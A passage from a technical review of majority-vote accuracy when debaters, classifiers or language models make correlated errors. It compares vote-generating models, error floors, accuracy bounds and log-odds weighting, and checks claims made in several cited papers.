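M − p = p(1−p)(2p−1) × (1−ρ)²/(1+ρ).

The part before the multiplication sign is the accuracy that three independent debaters gain over one. Correlation multiplies that gain by (1−ρ)²/(1+ρ), which is 0.74 at ρ = 0.1, 0.38 at 0.3 and 0.17 at 0.5. At p = 0.7, a fairly modest correlation of 0.3 cuts the gain by more than 60%, from 0.084 to 0.032, so M is 0.732. The three language models in *Unanimously Bullish* had an error correlation of 0.96, which leaves less than a thousandth of the gain. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the average model.

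### Five debaters and endlessly many

For the standard panel, the beta-binomial generator gives these probabilities for the number of right votes:

| Debaters right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.132 | 0.309 | 0.360 | 0.168 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.085 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.223 | 0.358 |

Adding the last three columns gives M = 0.744, compared with 0.837 for independent debaters. All five debaters are right together more than twice as often as before, but a majority needs only three right votes, so the other two don't help. The vote is less accurate because at most one debater is right on 13% of questions, up from 3%.

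Adding debaters still helps under this generator. Shteingart and colleagues' formula for the effect of two extra voters applies to each question separately, with Θ in place of p. The effect is negative on questions where Θ is below one half, but its average over the Beta distribution is positive whenever p exceeds one half. The average gains soon become tiny as more debaters are added.

| Debaters | Effective number | M, independent | M, beta-binomial |
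|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 0.837 | 0.744 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 0.874 | 0.751 |
| 9 | 2.65 | 0.901 | 0.755 |
| 25 | 3.05 | 0.983 | 0.766 |
| No limit | 3.33 | 1 | 0.773 |

If each debater has a 60% chance of being right on a question, the majority of a large enough panel is almost certainly right, and if each has a 40% chance, it is almost certainly wrong. As the panel grows, M therefore tends to the share of questions on which Θ exceeds one half. This limit, given in the last row, is 77.3% for this Beta distribution. The other 22.7% is the error floor, the error rate that remains however many debaters join the panel.

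Five debaters achieve 60% of the possible gain from voting here. An infinitely large panel is less accurate than three independent debaters, even though its effective number is 3.33, so the effective number overstates accuracy for this generator. It understates accuracy for the shared-draw generator, whose floor is only 9%.

### The floor under the Gaussian copula

Turkmen and colleagues prove a saturation theorem for the Gaussian copula with equally accurate debaters and the same latent correlation r for every pair. As the panel grows, its error rate tends to

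Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−p)/√r).

A debater in this model is wrong when its score, √r·U + √(1−r)·ξ, falls below Φ⁻¹(1−p). The proof has four steps.

1. Fix the shared draw at U = u. Only the private draws ξ still vary, so the debaters now err independently, each with probability Φ([Φ⁻¹(1−p) − √r·u]/√(1−r)).
2. As the panel grows, the share of wrong votes on that question settles at this probability.
3. The majority fails if the probability exceeds one half, which happens when u is below Φ⁻¹(1−p)/√r.
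4. U has a standard normal distribution, so this happens on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−p)/√r) of questions.

The floor is again the share of questions that most debaters get wrong. It falls to 0 as r goes to 0 and rises to 1−p, the error rate of a single debater, as r goes to 1.

For the standard panel, r is 0.475 and Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.524. The floor is Φ(−0.761), or 22.3%, close to the beta-binomial's 22.7%. Using 0.3 for r by mistake gives 16.9%, which understates the floor by more than five percentage points. Even at that lower correlation, an infinitely large panel does slightly worse than five independent debaters, whose error rate is 16.3%.

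Turkmen and colleagues state the theorem for the best possible rule, so no other way of counting the votes would lower the floor. They argue that the best rule must be the majority because the two answers are symmetric and equally likely beforehand. Symmetry alone isn't enough, because the pairs-only Bahadur panel is just as symmetric, but its best rule after a 3–2 split is to choose the minority's answer. In that panel, it is more common for exactly two debaters to be right than exactly three. The theorem is still correct. In the copula with p above one half, questions on which 40% of debaters fail are more common than questions on which 60% fail. The same holds for every such pair of percentages that add up to 100, so the majority's answer is always more likely to be right.

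A rule that used U would do much better, because it could reverse the vote when the majority was likely to be wrong. With infinitely many debaters, it would never be wrong. Turkmen and colleagues call the information lost by not observing a question's difficulty the "price of difficulty".

They conclude that further improvement has to come from choosing less correlated models, but accuracy matters at least as much in their formula. Lowering r from 0.475 to 0.30 cuts the floor from 22.3% to 16.9%, while raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 with r unchanged cuts it to 16.4%.

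### When a correlated majority still beats one debater

*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews whether Condorcet's theorem still holds when votes are correlated. The claim that the majority of a very large group is almost always right fails much more easily than the claim that a majority is more accurate than a single voter.

Berg (1993) and Ladha (1995) modeled votes as draws from an urn. If each draw adds another ball of the same color, the majority's chance of being right does not approach 100% as the group grows, though it is still higher than one person's. This urn produces beta-binomial votes, so the 22.7% floor is an example of their result. If voters instead draw without putting the balls back, that chance does approach 100%. Each right vote then leaves fewer balls for the right answer, so the correlation between votes is negative.

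Ladha (1993) allowed any distribution of success rates, as long as the voters are interchangeable. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), Ladha found that the majority still beats an individual under broad conditions, by a margin that shrinks as correlation rises. The opinion-leader model of Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) shows that these conditions are needed. Braha and de Aguiar summarize the model's result as an upper bound on accuracy that one very influential source can impose on a group of any size.

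In the standard panel, each debater's chance of being right is 0.86 when the leader is right but only 0.32 when the leader is wrong. A large majority therefore almost always agrees with the leader, who is right 70% of the time.

| Debaters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 25 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M with an opinion leader | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.742 | 0.739 | 0.708 | 0.700 |

A panel of five debaters does almost as well as it does under the beta-binomial generator. Beyond five, adding debaters makes the panel worse until the gain disappears. When the leader is wrong, a panel of five sometimes still reaches the right answer because three debaters happen to ignore the leader and judge correctly. A majority is less likely to do this in a large panel, where chance variation averages out.

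Ladha (1992) gave a guarantee that holds for any pattern of dependence. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state it in terms of the average accuracy p and the variance of the votes. If V is the variance of the average vote and p is above one half, then

M ≥ (p−½)² / [V + (p−½)²].

The bound requires only accuracies and pairwise correlations, but it is weak for small panels. For the standard panel, it guarantees a majority-vote accuracy of only 0.04/(0.092 + 0.04) = 0.30. Even with independent debaters, each with p = 0.7, it would take 13 of them for the bound to exceed the 0.7 accuracy of a single debater.

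Its main use is for large panels. If the average correlation shrinks toward 0 as the panel grows, V does too, and M approaches 1. If the correlation stays at a fixed ρ, V tends to ρp(1−p), and the bound guarantees that a large enough majority beats one debater when

ρ < (1 − 1/(2p))².

At p = 0.7 the limit is 0.082. The opinion-leader model shows that no weaker condition is enough if we know only accuracy and correlation. When ρ is below 0.082, enough debaters ignore the leader to outvote a mistaken leader and any followers, and M tends to 1. When ρ is just above 0.082, M tends to 0.7, the accuracy of one debater. In the beta-binomial model, though, the majority beats one debater at every correlation below 1. So for a panel with ρ = 0.3, whether a large majority beats one debater depends on why the debaters err together.

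### Why negative correlation helps and is hard to get

A negative ρ makes the variance of the average vote smaller than it is for independent debaters. When the standard panel has its lowest possible correlation, −0.19, three or four debaters vote correctly on every question, so the majority is always right.

Arrhenius and Markström give a similar example for any odd number of voters, in which exactly a bare majority of them is right on every question. With five voters, each is right on 60% of questions and ρ is −0.25. The number of right votes never varies, so V is 0 and Ladha's bound gives exactly 1, although they say that the bound is far too low in this case and tends to 0 as the group grows.

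Such panels would be hard to build. Since a variance can't be negative, ρ can't be below −1/(n−1), which is −0.25 for five debaters and −0.01 for 101. Shared difficulty can't produce a negative correlation. Debaters would need to be right on the questions that the others get wrong. Arrhenius and Markström suggest choosing people with different moral foundations, but they leave open whether careful selection could achieve this.

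Braha and de Aguiar describe a process that can produce negative correlation. Their voters repeatedly consult one another and a few leaders who never change their minds. With probability r (here a copying rate, not a latent correlation), a voter adopts the vote it encounters, and otherwise it takes the opposite side. The votes settle into a beta-binomial distribution with positive correlation when r is above one half, but the correlation is negative when r is below one half.

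But contrarian voters lose accuracy in exchange for this. In this model, a voter's accuracy minus ½ is proportional to (r − ½) times the difference between the number of leaders who are right and the number who are wrong. If most leaders are right, voters who usually oppose what they hear are wrong more often than right, and a majority vote then lowers accuracy further.

For language models, a smaller positive correlation is a more realistic aim. Yu and colleagues gave five models eight differently structured prompts per task on 12 benchmarks. The correlation was lower than with repeated samples from one prompt in 55 of the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, and 16% lower on average across all 60. The average correlation for each benchmark was still between 0.31 and 0.65. Majority accuracy barely changed, with average differences within two percentage points in either direction.

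### Questions on which most debaters are wrong

If each debater has a 40% chance of being right on a question and the votes are otherwise independent, the majority is right 32% of the time with five debaters, 15% with 25 and 2% with 101. A majority vote amplifies whatever tendency the debaters have on that question, even if their average accuracy across all questions is above one half.

Whether a large panel gains or loses overall depends on how many questions a debater has a better than even chance of getting right, and how many a worse than even chance. In the even mixture of 0.51 and 0.89 from Sasahara and colleagues, both chances are above one half, so the majority of a large enough panel is right on every question. If the chances are 0.49 and 0.91 instead, average accuracy is still 0.7 and ρ rises only from 0.17 to 0.21, but the majority of a large enough panel is wrong on every question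 in the harder half. M first rises to 0.738 with seven debaters, then falls back to 0.7 with about 160 and eventually approaches 0.5. The decline is slow, so a simulation that stops at 25 debaters would still show the majority beating a single debater.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) state as a general rule that, as one model answers each question more times, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. With more than two options, the most common answer may be right even if the model gives it less than half the time.

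For right/wrong votes, they also show that the difference between this limit and the accuracy of a single answer is at most 2p(1−p)(1−ρ). On a question with success rate Θ, a vote with unlimited voters changes accuracy by the smaller of Θ and 1−Θ, which is never more than 2Θ(1−Θ). Averaging 2Θ(1−Θ) over questions gives the bound. For the standard panel the bound is 0.294, four times the 0.073 that the beta-binomial panel gains. The bound is therefore less useful for predicting the gain than for showing that voting can add little when correlation is high. At p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9, for example, voting can add at most about four percentage points, whatever the mix of questions.

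Their experiments with 13 open-weight models show that voting helps little on questions of this kind. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a single answer was right 34.3% of the time on average, and at least one answer in a panel of 30 was right on 54.4% of problems. Yet increasing the panel from two to 30 members raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which lowered their accuracy, so the 34.3% doesn't measure their best performance.

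When debaters are wrong more often than right overall, correlation reduces the accuracy lost by voting. In the three-debater formula, the factor 2p−1 is then negative, so voting lowers accuracy, and correlation shrinks this loss just as it shrinks a gain. Yu and colleagues observed this with Mistral-7B, a small open model whose sampled answers on GSM8K were right about 43% of the time. If the samples had been independent across questions, a majority of 32 would have been right only 20.6% of the time. The measured figure was 42.4%, because the model solved some problems almost every time and failed others almost every time, so voting had little effect on accuracy.

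## Why accuracy and pairwise correlation do not fix the result

Suppose three debaters answer ten questions and each is right on six. Any two of them are both right on four questions and both wrong on two, so every pair has ρ = 1/6, or about 0.17. All three of these panels fit that description:

| Panel | All three right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
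| First | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 of 10 |

The panels come from *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues), which lists all 28 ways in which three classifiers can each get six of ten items right. Depending on the panel, the majority is right on four to nine items. With three independent classifiers, the majority would be right on 6.48 items on average.

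The three panels differ in how often all three debaters are right together. Let s be the probability that a given pair is right and t the probability that all three are. Adding up the three pairs counts a question once if exactly two debaters are right and three times if all of them are, so

M = 3s − 2t.

The panels all have s = 0.4, but their values of t are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A higher t makes the majority right less often, because a third right vote adds nothing when two already form a majority.

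Accuracies and pairwise correlations determine s but not t. For n debaters they give 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 equations, including the one that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three debaters, there are 7 equations for the probabilities of 8 patterns, but with nine there are only 46 equations for 512 patterns. The equations leave only the dependence among three or more debaters undetermined.

### Kaniovski's three voters

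Kaniovski works out the range of majority accuracy, M, for three voters with p = 0.75 and ρ = 0.2. Any two of them are both right with probability 0.5625 + 0.0375 = 0.6, so M = 1.8 − 2t, where t is the probability that all three are right. The possible values of t are limited because no pattern of right and wrong votes can have a negative probability. A given voter is the only one who is right with probability 0.75 − 1.2 + t, so t is at least 0.45. Nobody is right with probability 0.55 − t, so t is at most 0.55. Majority accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 0.70, which is below a single voter's 0.75, to 0.90.

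Kaniovski completes the distribution in three ways: the pairs-only Bahadur formula, the highest-entropy distribution, and the distribution closest to independence. The table also includes the shared draw and the beta-binomial for comparison.

| Distribution | All three right (t) | None right | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible M | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Closest to independent | 0.478 | 0.072 | 0.844 |
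| Shared draw | 0.488 | 0.063 | 0.825 |
| Highest entropy | 0.498 | 0.052 | 0.804 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.800 |
| Pairs-only Bahadur | 0.506 | 0.044 | 0.788 |
| Lowest possible M | 0.550 | 0 | 0.700 |

The 0.844 is exactly what three independent voters would achieve. Kaniovski proves that correlation never changes majority accuracy under the closest-to-independent formula. The formula corrects each pattern's probability according to which voters agree. Reversing every vote in a pattern doesn't change which voters agree, so a pattern and its mirror image get the same correction, and exactly one of the two has a right majority. Patterns with a right majority therefore receive half of the total correction. Since the total is zero, their combined probability, which is the majority accuracy, doesn't change.

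The mirror argument doesn't need voters to be equally accurate. Kaniovski states the theorem for equally accurate voters and says that it fails for accuracies of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.6, but the figure Kaniovski gives for that example, 0.72, is what three independent voters with those accuracies achieve. The theorem does need a simple majority. If all three voters had to be right, correlation would raise the chance of success from 0.422 to between 0.478 and 0.506, depending on the method.

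For five debaters with p = 0.7, the formula gives valid probabilities only up to ρ = 0.25. A panel with a correlation of 0.25 can therefore still match the 0.837 majority-vote accuracy of an independent panel.

Kaniovski's other theorem covers the pairs-only Bahadur formula, where correlation changes the majority accuracy of an odd panel by

ρ·n(n−1)·(½ − p)·C(n−2, (n−1)/2)·[p(1−p)]^((n−1)/2).

When p exceeds one half, positive correlation always lowers M here and negative correlation always raises it. For the standard panel, correlation lowers M from 0.837 to 0.678. Going from three debaters to five also lowers M here, from 0.708 to 0.678, but raises it from 0.732 to 0.744 under the beta-binomial. So p and ρ do not determine whether a larger panel raises or lowers M.

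### The possible range for the standard panel

With five debaters there are too many free probabilities for the algebra above, but we can still compute bounds by linear programming, as Kaniovski does. Because all accuracies and correlations are equal, we can shuffle the debaters' names at random on every question without changing p, ρ or M. That reduces the 32 unknowns to six, w₀ to w₅, where wₖ is the probability that exactly k debaters are right.

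```
choose       w0, w1, w2, w3, w4, w5, all at least 0
to minimize  w3 + w4 + w5        (then maximize it)
subject to   w0 + w1 +   w2 +   w3 +    w4 +    w5 = 1
                  w1 + 2*w2 + 3*w3 +  4*w4 +  5*w5 = 3.5
                       2*w2 + 6*w3 + 12*w4 + 20*w5 = 11.06
```

The second condition sets the accuracy, since 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. The third sets the correlation. Five debaters form 20 ordered pairs, each pair is right together with probability 0.553, and k right debaters form k(k−1) ordered pairs. The solutions are:

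| Debaters right | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest M | 0.006 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Highest M | 0.104 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.406 | 0.896 |

Both panels split three to two on 49% of questions, but on those questions the majority is always wrong in one panel and always right in the other.

These numbers can be checked without a solver. If k debaters are right, k(k−2)/15 is at most 1, and at most 0 when k is less than 3, so its average, (11.06 − 3.5)/15 = 0.504, can't exceed M. Similarly, k(8−k)/15 is at least 0, and at least 1 when k is 3 or more, so M can't exceed its average, (24.5 − 11.06)/15 = 0.896.

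### Patterns of success and failure

Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, derived these limits for teams of any size and named the two patterns that produce them. In the pattern of success, each correct majority has only as many correct votes as it needs, and nobody is right on the remaining questions, so no correct votes are wasted. In the pattern of failure, whenever the majority is wrong, the correct votes fall one short of a majority, and everybody is right on the remaining questions, which wastes as many correct votes as possible.

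If we fix only the accuracy of five debaters, at 0.7, the majority does worst under the pattern of failure, in which all five are right on half of the questions and two are right on the other half. The majority is then right on 50% of the questions. The pairwise correlation in this panel is 0.286, close to the standard panel's 0.3, so also fixing ρ at 0.3 raises the lowest possible majority accuracy M only from 0.500 to 0.504.

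Repeating the linear program for other correlations gives these ranges for five debaters at p = 0.7:

| ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest M | 0.980 | 0.952 | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.728 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.765 | 0.744 | 0.719 | 0.706 | 0.701 |
| Lowest M | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.560 | 0.504 | 0.560 | 0.616 | 0.672 |

Even at ρ = 0, M can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.98, because debaters can be uncorrelated in pairs and still depend on one another in larger groups. The lowest possible M falls as ρ rises to 0.286, then increases. Kuncheva and Whitaker also found that the worst of their simulated teams had positively related but not identical members.

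When correlation is very high, the choice of distribution has little effect on majority accuracy. For the three stock-picking models in *Unanimously Bullish*, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96, any distribution would give a majority accuracy between 0.591 and 0.611.

The extremes possible at moderate correlations could be atypical. Kuncheva and Whitaker enumerated all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each get 18 of 30 items right. Across these teams, the rank correlation between average ρ and majority accuracy was only 0.52 in absolute value, compared with at least 0.94 in the simulation where all pairs had roughly the same dependence. One team had a slightly negative average ρ of −0.065, yet its majority was right on 17 of the 30 items, one fewer than each member. The enumeration counts every arrangement equally, but real classifiers don't produce them equally often, so 0.52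 doesn't measure how well ρ would predict majority accuracy in practice.

### What the common generators give

The usual generators avoid the extremes but still disagree. For the standard panel, they give these probabilities for the number of right votes:

| Distribution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs-only Bahadur | 0.019 | 0.113 | 0.189 | 0.088 | 0.206 | 0.384 | 0.678 |
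| Beta-binomial | 0.049 | 0.085 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.223 | 0.358 | 0.744 |
| Highest entropy | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.110 | 0.158 | 0.250 | 0.344 | 0.753 |
| Shared draw | 0.092 | 0.020 | 0.093 | 0.216 | 0.252 | 0.328 | 0.796 |
| Closest to independent | 0.081 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.439 | 0.250 | 0.821 |

The last row uses Kaniovski's numerical method because the explicit formula gives negative probabilities at ρ = 0.3. The Gaussian copula gives 0.746 and the opinion-leader model 0.742, so four quite different constructions agree to within about one percentage point. Those four are probably more reliable for a panel of this size.

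Majority voting is more accurate under the shared draw than under most of the other generators because the shared draw so often makes all five debaters wrong together. This happens on 9.2% of questions, the highest rate of any generator and almost twice the rate under the beta-binomial. Three wrong votes are enough to make the majority wrong, so the fourth and fifth do no further harm. Because average accuracy is fixed, concentrating wrong votes on these questions leaves fewer for the close ones, where they could change the result.

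The gap is large compared with the effects people use simulations to measure. A shared-draw panel with ρ = 0.3 has about the same majority accuracy as a beta-binomial panel with ρ = 0.1. Someone who compared the two without knowing that they came from different generators could conclude that tripling the correlation does not reduce majority accuracy.

This also undermines a common argument for diversity. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025), which has a language model answer in several roles, derives an upper bound on the majority's error from p and ρ alone. Because the bound falls with ρ, the paper concludes that lower correlation improves majority accuracy. But a tighter bound doesn't mean a lower error. For the standard panel the bound is 0.70, far above the error under any of the generators. A beta-binomial panel with ρ = 0.2 has a majority accuracy of 0.765,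 lower than the shared draw's 0.796 at ρ = 0.3. The paper's conclusion holds under the extra assumption that the kind of dependence stays the same while ρ falls.

### Larger panels disagree more

As the panel grows, the generators move apart:

| Generator (p = 0.7, ρ = 0.3) | M with five debaters | M with no limit on debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared draw | 0.796 | 0.910 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.746 | 0.777 |
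| Beta-binomial | 0.744 | 0.773 |
| Opinion leader | 0.742 | 0.700 |

With the shared draw, a large panel fails only when the shared vote is wrong, which happens on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions. When there is no shared vote, the debaters are independent, and the majority of a large panel is almost certainly right. The opinion leader and the beta-binomial give nearly the same majority accuracy with five debaters, but differ by seven points in large panels.

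*Odds Law* (2026) explains why no formula using only p and ρ could predict these limits. By de Finetti's theorem, if voters are interchangeable and their number can grow without limit, their votes behave as though each question had its own success rate and the votes were independent given that rate. Accuracy and correlation fix the mean and variance of that rate, but not how often it falls below one half, and that frequency limits a large panel's accuracy.

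Large panels can have very different accuracy even when the debaters' individual accuracy and ρ are fixed. Suppose debaters are always right on 40.6% of questions, always wrong on 0.6%, and right about half of the time on the remaining 58.8%. Their accuracy is then 0.7 and ρ is 0.3. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches about 0.994 if the success rate on the uncertain questions is slightly above one half, or about 0.406 if it is slightly below. No real benchmark looks like this, but the example shows that a large panel's accuracy depends on the questions where debaters are close to even, and ρ gives almost no information about those.

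Estimates for language models have the same problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* considers agents with accuracy 0.8 and takes correlations from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those measured between open-weight models of different families. In its Gaussian model, the error rate of an infinitely large majority would be between 21% and 90% of a single agent's. With a shared draw that has the same accuracy and the same correlation between right/wrong records, it would be only about 13% to 61%. Determining which range is right would also require measurements of three or more models at a time.

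### A claim to tolerate a correlation of 0.99

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits a job into small tasks, gives each task to several cheap language models and accepts the most common answer. The target is the industrial "Six Sigma" standard of 3.4 errors per million. They calculate that models with a 5% error rate can meet it with 13 votes if their errors are independent. They also say the design is robust to correlation, and put the highest tolerable correlation ρ for eleven agents at about 0.99.

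Their own formula contradicts this. For an error rate ε and a majority error of E if the agents were independent, they state that the majority error with correlation is at most

(1 − ρ)E + ρε.

At ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 this is about 4.95%, or 49,500 errors per million, practically the same as one agent. To stay below a target T, the correlation must satisfy

ρ ≤ (T − E)/(ε − E).

The paper instead prints (ε − T)/(ε − E), which is 1 minus the correct expression. This looks like an algebra slip, but it puts the tolerable correlation near 1 when it should be near 0. Eleven independent agents make 5.8 errors per million, which already misses the target. Thirteen make about 1.0 per million, so they can tolerate a correlation of about 0.00005.

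Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families and called it well below the tolerance thresholds. According to their formula, the error can't fall below ρε = 0.004 however many agents vote. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target.

The formula is exact for the shared-draw generator, in which the agents either all share one outcome or all err independently. Its proof assumes this generator, and the error can be larger for others, so the formula isn't a general bound either. For the standard panel it gives an error rate of 20.4%, while the beta-binomial panel is wrong 25.6% of the time.

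The paper nevertheless reports 3.4 errors per million in its evaluation, and an error rate of 0.11% with five agents. That rate is close to the 0.116% expected of independent agents, whereas the formula that includes correlation gives 0.51%. Accuracy and correlation alone don't rule out the reported figures. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.08, exactly two of five agents could be wrong on 6.3% of tasks and exactly one on 12.4%, and the majority would never be wrong. Mistaken agents may also give different wrong answers, which helps the right one win. But it would be strange if a majority never erred together, and Patel and colleagues say that voting can't correct a bias that all agents share. Their system collects more votes when the first five disagree, which doesn't help when all five make the same mistake.

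### One correlation was enough for some real ensembles

Lim and Durrant (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, found that ρ is still useful for predicting the majority vote of ordinary classifiers. They measured an ensemble's average accuracy and average pairwise correlation, put both into the Pólya–Eggenberger distribution, and compared the predicted majority accuracy with the real one. For positive correlations this distribution is the beta-binomial, but it also allows a small amount of negative correlation.

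They trained linear classifiers, support vector machines and random forests, and varied the members of each ensemble by giving them random parts or random projections of the input. In one synthetic task, the majority vote was right 67.1% of the time with 50 classifiers (the model predicted 66.9%) and 73.6% with 100 (predicted 72.6%). On six real datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews, they used ensembles of 100, estimated the two parameters on half of the test data and checked the prediction on the other half. The largest error in any setting was 4.6 percentage points, and most were below two. Using Yule's Q in place of ρ in the same distribution gave much worse predictions, and so did a model that assumed independence.

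This is consistent with the weak correlations Kuncheva and Whitaker found in their breast cancer teams. They compared each diversity measure on its own with the vote's gain over the best member, while Lim and Durrant combined ρ with accuracy in a full distribution and predicted the vote's accuracy.

The beta-binomial should suit these ensembles because each member gets its own random draw of inputs from the same training data. For a given test item, the members' votes are therefore independent and equally likely to be right, as they are in the generator. Only the Beta shape of the success rates is a guess, and the results suggest that it is a good one.

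The model did worst when each classifier received very few inputs, such as two out of 10,000. In some of these ensembles, accuracy did not rise steadily as members joined. A beta-binomial majority with p above one half always improves with size, so no choice of ρ could have reproduced that. Lim and Durrant also propose choosing between ensembles of equal average accuracy by taking the one with the lower ρ + (1−ρ)/n. This rule works within their model, but with an opinion leader it would select 25 debaters over five, even though the larger panel is less accurate.

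Panels of different language models fit the beta-binomial's assumptions less well than these ensembles do, but its predictions are still surprisingly close for Kohli's nine judges. With an accuracy of about 0.675 and a correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine are right on 288 of 1,000 items and all wrong on 47. The actual counts were 290 and 51. The shared draw predicts a similar number of items that all nine get right, 282, but more than twice as many that all nine get wrong. Reporting how often the whole panel is wrong therefore makes the two generators easy to tell apart.

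## Weighted voting when accuracies and correlations are known

A majority vote gives the same weight to a debater who is right 60% of the time as to one who is right 90% of the time. If the experimenter knows the accuracies and the debaters err independently, Bayes' rule gives the best weight for each vote. Correlation changes these weights, and in some panels an accurate debater's vote should count against the answer it supports.

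### Log-odds weights

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely before anyone votes. Let xᵢ be +1 if debater i votes yes and −1 if it votes no. A debater with accuracy pᵢ votes yes with probability pᵢ when yes is right and 1−pᵢ when no is right. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds of yes by pᵢ/(1−pᵢ), and a no vote divides them by the same number. If the debaters err independently, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

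ln[P(yes | votes) / P(no | votes)] = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)).

The best rule answers yes when the sum is positive and no when it is negative, because this always picks the more probable answer. The weight is 0 for a debater who guesses at random, 0.85 for an accuracy of 0.7, 1.39 for 0.8 and 2.20 for 0.9. It is negative for accuracies below 0.5, since the vote of a debater who is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer.

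The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) credits both them and a 1979 proof by Shapley. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) adds two constants to the sum, one for how likely each answer is beforehand and one for how much a right decision is worth in each case. The first constant works like an extra voter. If yes is right on 80% of questions, it adds 1.39 to the yes side, as much as a debater with accuracy 0.8 who always votes yes. When the constants outweigh all the debaters together, consulting the panel cannot change the decision.

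A debater's accuracy may also depend on which answer is right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the formula for this case. If a debater is right on 95% of the questions whose answer is yes and 45% of those whose answer is no, its yes vote adds ln(0.95/0.55) = 0.55 to the log-odds of yes, and its no vote subtracts ln(0.45/0.05) = 2.20. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 if the two answers are equally common, but its no vote shifts the log-odds four times as much as its yes vote.

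In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) give each model a weight of ln((K−1)p/(1−p)), where K is the number of options and p is the model's accuracy, and choose the option with the largest total weight. A model that is right on 40% of four-option questions gets a weight of 0.69, whereas the two-option formula would give it a negative weight. They shuffle the option labels at random so that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose each wrong label. But shuffling doesn't make errors independent, because models that choose the same wrong option still vote for the same label.

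### When log-odds weights give a familiar rule

Equally accurate debaters get equal weights, so a plain majority vote is the best rule if they are also independent. It can still be the best rule when accuracies differ, because the weights affect the result only by determining which groups of debaters outweigh which others. In an odd panel whose members are all better than a coin flip, log-odds voting is the same as majority voting if a bare majority made up of the least accurate members outweighs the rest. Two debaters with accuracy 0.78 and three with 0.7 meet this condition, but two with 0.8 and three with 0.7 just miss it. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* covers the general question, including when the best rule is a majority vote among only the most accurate members.

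When one debater's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others, the best rule is to follow that debater. Shapley and Grofman's example has three voters with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The first two have weights of 0.20 and 0.41, which together are less than the third's 0.85, so they can never change the answer. A majority vote would be right only 67.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the best voter alone. Raising the weakest voter's accuracy to 0.65 makes majority voting the best rule, with an accuracy of 71.9%. One debater rarely outweighs the rest of a larger panel. To outweigh four others who each have an accuracy of 0.7, a debater would need an accuracy of almost 0.97.

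Many panels fall between these extremes. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, Shapley and Grofman's best rule follows the two strongest voters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. It is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority vote and 90% for one strong voter alone. Weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same decisions as the log-odds weights, so small errors in the weights often don't reduce accuracy.

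Shapley and Grofman point out that each log-odds weight depends only on the debater's own accuracy, so the experimenter can set a debater's weight once and keep it in any panel. This works only when errors are independent, because if they are correlated, the right weight also depends on who else is voting.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Let debaters A and B have accuracy 0.8, and C, D and E have accuracy 0.7. Under log-odds weights, A and B have a combined weight of 2.77, slightly more than the other three's 2.54. A and B therefore decide every question on which they agree, and a majority of C, D and E decides the rest.

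If all five err independently, A and B are both right on 64% of questions and disagree on 32%. The majority of the other three is right 78.4% of the time, so the two rules score

log-odds weights: 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.784 = 0.891

equal weights: 0.64 × 0.973 + 0.32 × 0.784 + 0.04 × 0.343 = 0.887.

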